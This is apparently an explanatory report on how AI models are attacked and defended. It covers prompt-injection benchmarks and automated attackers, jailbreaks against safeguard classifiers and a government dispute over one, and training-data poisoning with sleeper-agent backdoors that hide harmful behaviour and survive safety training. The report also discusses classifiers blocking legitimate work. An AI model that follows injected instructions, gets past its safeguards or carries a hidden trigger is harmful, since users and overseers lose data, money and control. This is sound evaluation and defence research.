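Gray Swan, a security company that specialises in attacking AI systems, provides an outside check. *Your AI agent can be compromised*, by Gray Swan's Mateusz Dziemian (2026), describes the competition whose environments OpenAI copied. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to get agents running on 13 leading models to do something harmful without the user noticing, and they succeeded at least sometimes with every model. The paper on the competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so some developers helped to write up their own models' failures.

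Gray Swan turns the best attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept attacks that worked on many models. The benchmark tests agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer through its screen. An attack succeeds if it makes the agent do something hard to undo, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money.

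Against Fable 5.1, an attacker had a 0.1 per cent chance of success with one attempt, 0.7 per cent with ten and 1.0 per cent with fifteen. Almost all the weakness was in operating a computer through its screen, where an attacker with fifteen attempts had a 4.1 per cent chance, compared with 0.3 per cent in coding and zero in tool use. The most resistant model from another company in Anthropic's comparison was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2 per cent after fifteen attempts. Most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent.

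Anthropic ran these tests without its special protections against injection, so they come close to measuring the model alone. However, the safeguards that detect dangerous requests about hacking or biology stayed on, and when one of them flags a request, an older model answers instead. That happened in 23 per cent of the runs. It made no visible difference here but a large one in another test.

Anthropic also left out models that the competitors had attacked directly, because attacks work better on the model they were written for. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that every model in it faced attacks written for other models.

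### What happens after many attempts

An attacker rarely has to stop after one try. Suppose that each attempt has a chance p of success. It fails with chance 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with chance (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with chance

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Fable 5.1, p is 0.1 per cent and k is 15, which gives 1 − 0.999^15, or about 1.5 per cent. Gray Swan measured 1.0 per cent.

Multiplying the chances together like this assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Neither assumption is quite true, but rounding can explain most of this particular gap. Anthropic reports five successes in 7,124 runs, which is 0.07 per cent. With that figure, the formula gives 1.05 per cent, almost exactly the measured value.

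The gap is real for models that fail more often. The last two rows below come from an older Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
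| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed because some scenarios are harder than others. If attacks work 10 per cent of the time in one scenario and never in another, the average is 5 per cent, and the formula predicts near-certain success over 100 attempts. But the attacker will almost surely break the first scenario and never break the second, so the measured success rate is 50 per cent. An attacker who keeps failing has probably met a hard scenario and would have better odds against another target.

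This is some comfort to a single well-defended company, but much less to a provider with millions of users. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each of a million emails has a 0.1 per cent chance of working, the attacker can expect about a thousand successes. Copies of one model tend to resist or fail together, which makes the actual number less predictable but doesn't change the average.

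The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success. It gives the fifteenth attempt the same chance as the first, but an attacker who learns from each failure should do better on later attempts.

In OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell eighteenfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. The improvement was smaller in external tests using 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, where the chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent. Converting these two figures to single-attempt rates with the same formula would raise the improvement only to about three and a half times. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so training may not account for all of the improvement. The resistance that OpenAI trained into Astra does seem to carry over to attacks that people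 devised, but to a much lesser degree.

### Fixed tests go out of date

Both benchmarks are static, meaning that the attacks are fixed before the test begins. A static test is cheap to run, repeatable and good for comparing models, but it becomes less informative once developers have learned to pass it. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on the company's test of known attacks arriving through connected apps. GPT-5.3 Instant, a much older model, had scored 0.998. OpenAI has since dropped the test. The version of Sol that Gray Swan's attacks beat 27 per cent of the time within fifteen attempts came out a month before the one that scored 1.000.

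Gray Swan adds new attacks to its benchmark as people invent them. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 2.8 per cent against Fable 5. In the September version, which had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the figures were 4.8 and 6.5 per cent. The increase probably came from better attacks rather than weaker models, and the almost perfect scores in July were probably due in part to the older list of attacks.

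The best-known argument for harder testing is *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. The team used adaptive attacks, in which a human or automated attacker changes the attack after seeing how the target responds, and got success rates above 90 per cent against most of the defences. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that fixed lists of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

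### A stronger attacker in the same scenarios

Anthropic's harder test uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns by trial and error, with some help from people. In the coding version, Shade makes 200 attempts to misdirect a coding agent in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan first trains it on those same scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new ones.

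For the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan also supplied a second version of Shade, which it had trained longer and on more varied attacks. The table compares the two versions, with the models' step-by-step reasoning on and the protections against injection off.

| Model | Success rate per attempt, earlier Shade | Success rate per attempt, stronger Shade | Scenarios the stronger Shade broke at least once |
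|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

The Opus 5 row is the most alarming. With the same model and scenarios, a stronger attacker raised the attack success rate from under 3 per cent to over 90 per cent. Opus 5 did slightly worse than Fable 5 against the stronger attacker, though it looked a good deal safer in the first column.

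The test conditions are highly permissive, as Anthropic says. The attacker trains on the exact test scenarios and then gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated failures may reveal the attack. With Anthropic's protections on, attack success rates were far lower.

But the conditions are closer to real life than they sound. An attacker who wants to misdirect a popular coding agent can subscribe to it, set up an ordinary project and practise until something works, without anyone at the eventual target seeing the failures. GPT-Red did much the same with the simulated vending machine. The test with the earlier Shade was even lenient on the models in one respect, because Shade had trained against earlier models, not the ones it had to beat.

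### The older model behind the failures

The result for Fable 5.1 needs more careful interpretation because all of the stronger Shade's successes came while an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, was doing the work.

Fable 5.1 is very capable at hacking, so Anthropic runs it with a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks for signs of a cyberattack. When the classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The classifier often flags coding work, and it sent about 64 per cent of the requests in this test to Opus 4.8. The overall attack success rate was 56.87 per cent, so the stronger Shade must have succeeded against Opus 4.8 in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests directly, and none of the attacks on them worked.

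If n attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 2,826 failures that is about 0.1 per cent, which would be excellent if the attempts were a random sample, but the classifier had removed the requests that looked most like hacking. Those may well have included the best attacks, and nobody knows how Fable 5.1 would have handled them. The attempts also came from just 40 scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 2,826 independent attempts would.

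Other tests in the card show that Fable 5.1 isn't immune. Anthropic tested browser use with attacks it had developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded. Eight of those successes were against Fable 5.1 with no older model involved, as were four of the five successes on the Gray Swan benchmark. Shade succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against agents that operate a computer through its screen, once against Fable 5.1 and once against Opus 4.8.

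It hardly matters to a customer which model followed the injected instructions, because the agent had the customer's files and permissions either way. A safeguard against one danger had exposed the agent to another, and Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact. But which model it was matters a lot for the question of what training can do, because the 56.87 per cent figure mostly reflects how Opus 4.8 behaved.

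On the July version of the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded only 5.5 per cent of the time after fifteen attempts. The stronger version of Shade then succeeded against it on most single attempts. Sonnet 5 is a cleaner case, because no other model stood in for it in the test with the earlier Shade. It was the most resistant of the four models in both tests, but the stronger Shade still got through at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. So a new attacker can restore a high success rate against models that had seemed well trained, at least in coding. Fable 5.1 may be the exception, but the published tests can't yet confirm it.

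### Thousands of copies of the same attack

A study from November 2026 suggests one reason why training sometimes fails to carry over. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same small model in 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39 per cent and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

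The team then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks they hadn't seen. PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on it in 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 of 40 for the other copy. The researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates are high by design. The difference of eight tasks could be due to chance, but the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups the team tried.

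The researchers think that once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to repeat the trick in different words. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that the tool could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on these attacks learns to resist a few tricks very thoroughly.

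The researchers' solution, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for using one it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves what the user asked for. That is closer to the judgement a good assistant needs than learning to recognise suspicious text, and it seems to avoid the common side effect of the agent abandoning its work whenever something looks odd. The hardened model finished 64.95 per cent of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86 per cent.

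Standard attacks on a public test called AgentDojo worked less than half a per cent of the time against agents trained with PIPETTE. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still broke up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks. The models were small, and much larger ones may give different results. Even so, the study makes the claim "we trained on thousands of successful attacks" much less impressive, and a developer who makes it should also say how many techniques those attacks covered.

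### What would settle the question

Published figures are hard to compare. VentureBeat's survey of what the main developers had disclosed by mid-2026 showed that Anthropic reported tests for four kinds of agent, with repeated attempts for some, while OpenAI reported a single score on known attacks and Google reported nothing on injection for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's September card clearly improved on this by including Gray Swan's results over fifteen attempts. Models also change faster than the tests. Both September cards predate Fable 5.2, released in November, and Gemini 4 Argon, which became generally available in October with added real-time screening, according to Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*.

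A decisive test would start after the developer had finished training the model. Human and automated attackers who had played no part in that training would have weeks to practise on the model itself, rather than an older one, with no added protections. The testers would then try the resulting attacks in new scenarios and report the success rate for each scenario and each number of attempts, along with how often the agent still finished the user's work. They would need to repeat the test for several releases, with new attackers each time.

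If success rates stayed low for new attackers across releases, that would support the view that resistance can be trained in practice. If every new attacker started with a high success rate that fell only after the developer trained on its attacks, training would be a more sophisticated way of blocking known tricks. The jump between the two versions of Shade looks like the second pattern, and the 2,826 failed attacks on Fable 5.1 look a little like the first. Running those same 40 scenarios on Fable 5.1 with the classifier off would be an easy way to learn more, but Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on.

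To show that attacks succeed less than once in a million attempts, testers would need about three million attempts without a success, and one new technique could make all of them irrelevant. Google's security team seems to have accepted that even very good results have limits. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), Adam Gavish writes that injection isn't the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on." The acceptable success rate depends on what the agent can do. One success in a thousand attempts may be tolerable for an assistant that sorts newsletters but is far too many for one that can pay invoices.

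## Do safeguards against misuse hold against determined users?

Today's best safeguards stop most people who want to misuse a model, but a skilled team with a few days can usually get something past them. Shortly before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, attacked the model's safeguards for a few hours and got answers to hacking questions that the safeguards were meant to block. Bounty hunters made about 100,000 attempts on very similar safeguards and succeeded twice, both times on simple tasks. Anthropic and the US government publicly disagreed about how much such bypasses matter.

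A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get past an AI system's safeguards. The user is the attacker, and the victim is someone outside the conversation, such as the owner of a computer that the user wants to break into. This differs from a prompt injection, which harms the user by getting their assistant to follow instructions from someone else, such as those in a stranger's email. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes every message, can start again after each refusal, and doesn't need a flaw in the code.

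### Refusals and classifiers

Developers first train the model to refuse harmful requests by showing it such requests paired with refusals, and harmless ones paired with helpful answers. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist injections in much the same way. In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model gave no harmful help in 96.94 per cent of tests with a single harmful request, across 16 subjects and seven languages. It refused only 0.01 per cent of legitimate requests on the same subjects.

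About three in a hundred harmful requests still get some help, even when the user hasn't tried to get around the safeguards. A user can also argue with a refusal, because the same model processes the user's arguments and determines whether to refuse.

The second layer is therefore separate from the model's own judgement. Fable 5's safeguard against hacking has two stages. A small program called a probe checks every conversation by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates. When the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a safeguard classifier, a second language model trained on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks from Anthropic's automated attackers. The system uses both results to decide whether to block. After a block in Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 takes over, as it did in the Shade tests, and the user gets a notice.

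On a benchmark where a model tries to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, these safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They took an average of 27 turns to do so, because a long hacking task can look like ordinary programming at the start.

### Blocked requests that were legitimate

A classifier's developer has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so roughly 99 in every 100 blocked requests would be legitimate. A more lenient setting would let many of those through but would also miss more harmful ones.

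Anthropic set Fable 5's classifier to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past it reaches only harmless material. The company calls this a safety margin. At launch it reported that more than 95 per cent of sessions never switched to the older model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quoted that figure but noted that examples of the filters triggering were already spreading online and that the filters seemed quite sensitive. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August but still barred work, such as virology and toxicology, that could serve either medicine or weapons.

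Better classifiers can reduce these mistakes, but even a classifier working as intended blocks some legitimate work. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, make requests that look just like a criminal's. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference is who is doing the work and with whose permission, which a classifier can't determine from the request. The company plans to keep blocking such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are trustworthy.

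### Tests before the release

Anthropic and its outside testers used hacking tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so a failure would suggest that the safeguards had worked rather than that the model lacked the skill. Many of the testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 that had safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step malicious actions, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
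| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5 per cent of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak | A working attack on a Firefox flaw, and several simpler tasks |
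| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success in creating ransomware |

The improvement over earlier models is large. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57 per cent of the tasks against Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards. But the bounty results overstate how strong the safeguards are, because participants couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and real attackers may be able to do both. The institute and Trajectory Labs got further in days than the bounty hunters did in roughly 1,000 hours, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of the safeguards' strength.

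### The dispute over Fable 5

Within days of Fable 5's release on June 9, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got it to give useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said some of the published outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained general information that was already public. Anthropic also argued that users can talk nearly all language models out of refusing, but that doing so does not disable the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

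Meanwhile, US officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found another way past the safeguards. On June 12, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gives to trusted partners. The order used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, but it also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

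In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, the administration said the report of the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

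The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

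Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The company says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about danger, because it named the other models and anyone with the report could repeat the comparison. The government may have been more worried that a safeguard had failed on a model with exceptional hacking skills, since the next person to get past it might ask for something worse. That worry could be justified even if Anthropic is right about the danger.

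### What makes a jailbreak "universal"

Anthropic's defence relied heavily on the distinction between universal and task-specific jailbreaks. In the system card, a universal jailbreak unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once, while a task-specific jailbreak helps with only one. Someone with a universal jailbreak can therefore carry out a whole attack without finding a new trick at every step. Anthropic said in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

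CNAS defines the term by whether the same added text works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated subjects. It separately considers depth, which is whether the jailbreak works for one answer, throughout a long conversation, or through hours of work by an agent.

The UK institute's jailbreak shows why the definition matters. It got answers to single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which sounds fairly broad, but it could not reliably get the model to complete a long task. It might well count as universal but shallow under CNAS's definition, but it falls short of Anthropic's because the tasks that matter most are the long ones. Experts could therefore still get a good many forbidden answers from a model that has no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's sense.

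### Grading severity

After the model's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on the sum of four scores:

- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
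- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

A critical jailbreak would score high on most of these criteria. For example, it might give even experts a dangerous new ability, help with many kinds of attack, and use a method that is already public. Reviewers can raise the final level if the sum of the scores seems too low, but they can't lower it.

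Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is graded no further and gets a 0 overall. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the Amazon technique would presumably score zero too.

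Anthropic's scale is a sensible way to decide which reports to deal with first. But its grades will tend to fall as other companies' models improve, even if attackers as a whole are becoming more dangerous. The scale would also rate the jailbreak behind Anthropic's worst week as informational, which is convenient for the company. CNAS proposes fairly similar criteria, but wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge the severity themselves. That would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the government each relied on their own reading of the same report.

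### How much effort it takes

The best public evidence on how much effort it takes to jailbreak a model comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, the second of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

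Safeguards have improved unevenly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the institute's red team, the speaker said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse but had weaker protection against other harms. All the models remained vulnerable. The speaker credited the improvement to companies' spending on classifiers and robustness training rather than to more capable models, so developers can't expect greater capability alone to eliminate jailbreaks.

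Attackers have improved as well. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its latest defences had withstood more than 1,700 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak. In February, the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In April, the institute found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the result as hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Trajectory Labs then spent about five days using the institute's method against Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8. It got answers to some single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak.

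Researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran a broader automated test with 7,826 harmful requests, reported in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026). Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed ways of disguising a request hardly worked any more. Most successes came from adaptive attackers. The later *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) added Fable 5.1 and counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five AI judges agreed.

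Several hours of expert work would deter casual troublemakers and perhaps many criminals. But if the resulting jailbreak is easy to copy, only one person has to do that work. Anthropic tries to limit this by keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it can look for successful jailbreaks and shut them down. None of these defences apply to someone who has the model's weights, because they can run the model without the classifiers.

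### Blocking a technique and patching a flaw

The OpenBSD repair rejects every message of the bad kind, and no legitimate connection needs such a message. Anthropic's new classifier, by contrast, learned to recognise the Amazon technique from examples. It can misclassify requests that resemble those examples without matching them, and it blocks some innocent programmers. According to CNAS, more data can sharpen the boundary between what a model refuses and what it accepts, but no model generalises perfectly.

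A safeguard that blocks "over 99 per cent" of attempts could still let a persistent attacker through. If 1 per cent of attempts got through, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and someone who triggers the classifier 99 times is likely to attract attention. But the figure covers only one known technique, and attackers can look for others.

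Tests against old jailbreaks have the same limit. The security company 0DIN tried its collection of known jailbreaks on three Claude models and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long tasks, and that OpenAI has checked it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. OpenAI also ran new automated attacks and trained Astra to be more cautious with users the company has flagged as high-risk. Astra is OpenAI's first broadly released model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking, which makes its safeguards matter more. That level describes the model's capabilities and is unrelated to Anthropic's "critical" rating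 for jailbreaks.

Some software security practices carry over to AI, such as rewarding people who report problems privately. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports of hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5, but it now accepts them from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement, and lets researchers tell other affected companies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme's openness but wants it to cover other dangers, such as biological weapons. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes, and the article names Google DeepMind among the developers where the situation is much worse.

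### Measuring lasting progress

The most useful measure would be the effort a skilled team needs to find a new jailbreak after the developer has blocked all the old ones. If that effort rose from hours to weeks and stayed there over several releases, even after someone published a better method of attack, the safeguards would be improving faster than the attackers. The same team would have to run the tests each time, with the same access and long tasks, and compare the help it obtained with what weaker models offer. Developers would also have to publish how much legitimate work the safeguards blocked, since a company can make any model harder to misuse by making it refuse more.

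Nobody has published such a series. The UK institute comes closest, but it had little time and had to adapt its methods to Fable 5's long tasks. It warns against comparing this effort with its other tests. Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula reviewed the system card without testing the models themselves. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, partly because some depend on Anthropic's internal tools. The researchers found similar practices across the industry.

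## Can tampering with training data be detected?

Researchers can often detect tampering in a small model when they have clean models to compare it with. It is not known whether anyone could do the same for a leading model trained on much of the public web, and a proof shows that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. The proof assumes that the attacker runs the training. Planting a backdoor is harder for someone who can only slip documents into the training data, although a 2025 experiment showed that it may take very few documents.

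### How working code learns a backdoor

The company with the email assistant trains its model further on old correspondence, a step called fine-tuning. The training program treats the attacker's messages, with their odd phrase and approved payment, like any others. If k of the N training examples come from the attacker, the program is trying to reduce

(1/N) × [ total error on the N − k clean examples + total error on the k poisoned examples ]

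The attacker's trigger phrase appears in none of the clean examples, so the model can learn to respond to it as the attacker wants without getting worse at anything else. Total error falls on both the clean and the poisoned examples, so the training run looks successful to the company.

Wang and Luan's survey groups poisoning with jailbreaks because in both cases an attacker's data changes what a model does. But poisoning affects every customer's conversations with the model, not just one conversation as a jailbreak does.

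### Why ordinary tests miss it

A tester who never types a backdoor's trigger sees the model behave normally. If the trigger were three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion possibilities, and a million test prompts would cover almost none of them. An automated attacker like GPT-Red learns from attempts that partly succeed, but a well-made backdoor may not respond at all to a nearly correct trigger. In one of the experiments described below, phrases that closely resembled the trigger did not activate the backdoor.

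A trigger can also be something ordinary. In 2024, Anthropic trained models with deliberate backdoors, which it called sleeper agents, to see whether safety training would remove the backdoors. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, points out that context as ordinary as the date could switch these models from helpful to harmful behaviour, so they would pass a standard safety evaluation. The backdoors survived three common kinds of safety training, according to The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive, says Anthropic study*. Adversarial training taught the models to hide the behaviour better.

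The safeguards around a model can have the same problem, since many of them are trained models too. An attacker who had planted a backdoor in a safeguard classifier through its fine-tuning data wouldn't need to spend days looking for a jailbreak. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of the conditions under which testers who can only send inputs to the classifier would miss such a backdoor.

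### The 250-document experiment

To poison pretraining, a model's first and largest round of training, an attacker needs to get text onto web pages that developers collect. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, so poisoning a larger model, which trains on more data, would take more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model's weights). Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all in the two smaller sizes, got half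 or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The backdoor was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high for text that is hard to predict, such as gibberish. An increase of 50 indicates noticeably broken text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The backdoor also took hold at about the same stage of training in models of different sizes.

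The team repeated the test with other behaviours. It resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at the trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The team then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The model kept its ordinary abilities and still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong. The team got similar results when it fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

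### A fixed count against a fixed percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. A model with P parameters trains on about 20P tokens, so the poisoned share is 420,000 / 20P, which halves whenever the model doubles in size. The table compares this attack with one that needs 0.1 per cent of the training data, the figure in an earlier study that Souly and colleagues cite.

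| Model size | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

For the largest model, the old assumption overestimated the number of web pages an attacker would need by a factor of about 600. One person could write the 250 pages needed in a few weeks, or have a language model write them in an afternoon. Producing the 155,000 pages implied by the old assumption would take an organisation and would probably attract attention.

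Even the larger amount may be achievable. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a typical public training set.

The reason the count stays flat is less certain. Larger models are trained on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but they also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects may roughly cancel. If the count held for a model trained on ten trillion tokens, about one token in 24 million would be poisoned. That is a large extrapolation, since the biggest model in the experiment is small by current standards.

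### What the experiment leaves open

Poisoned training data can easily teach a model to produce gibberish. A useful attack might instead teach an agent to find a certain kind of file and secretly alter it, and nobody knows whether that takes 250 poisoned examples or 250,000.

The bigger gap is that Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. In their language-switching test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Earlier evidence is mixed. One study found that gibberish backdoors lasted through two kinds of further training, though its models had at most 7 billion parameters. The sleeper-agents study found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger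 models, but those backdoors weren't planted during pretraining.

Fine-tuning is the more immediate worry for a company like the one with the email assistant. Less training follows it that might remove the backdoor, and its data comes from sources that a stranger can write to.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

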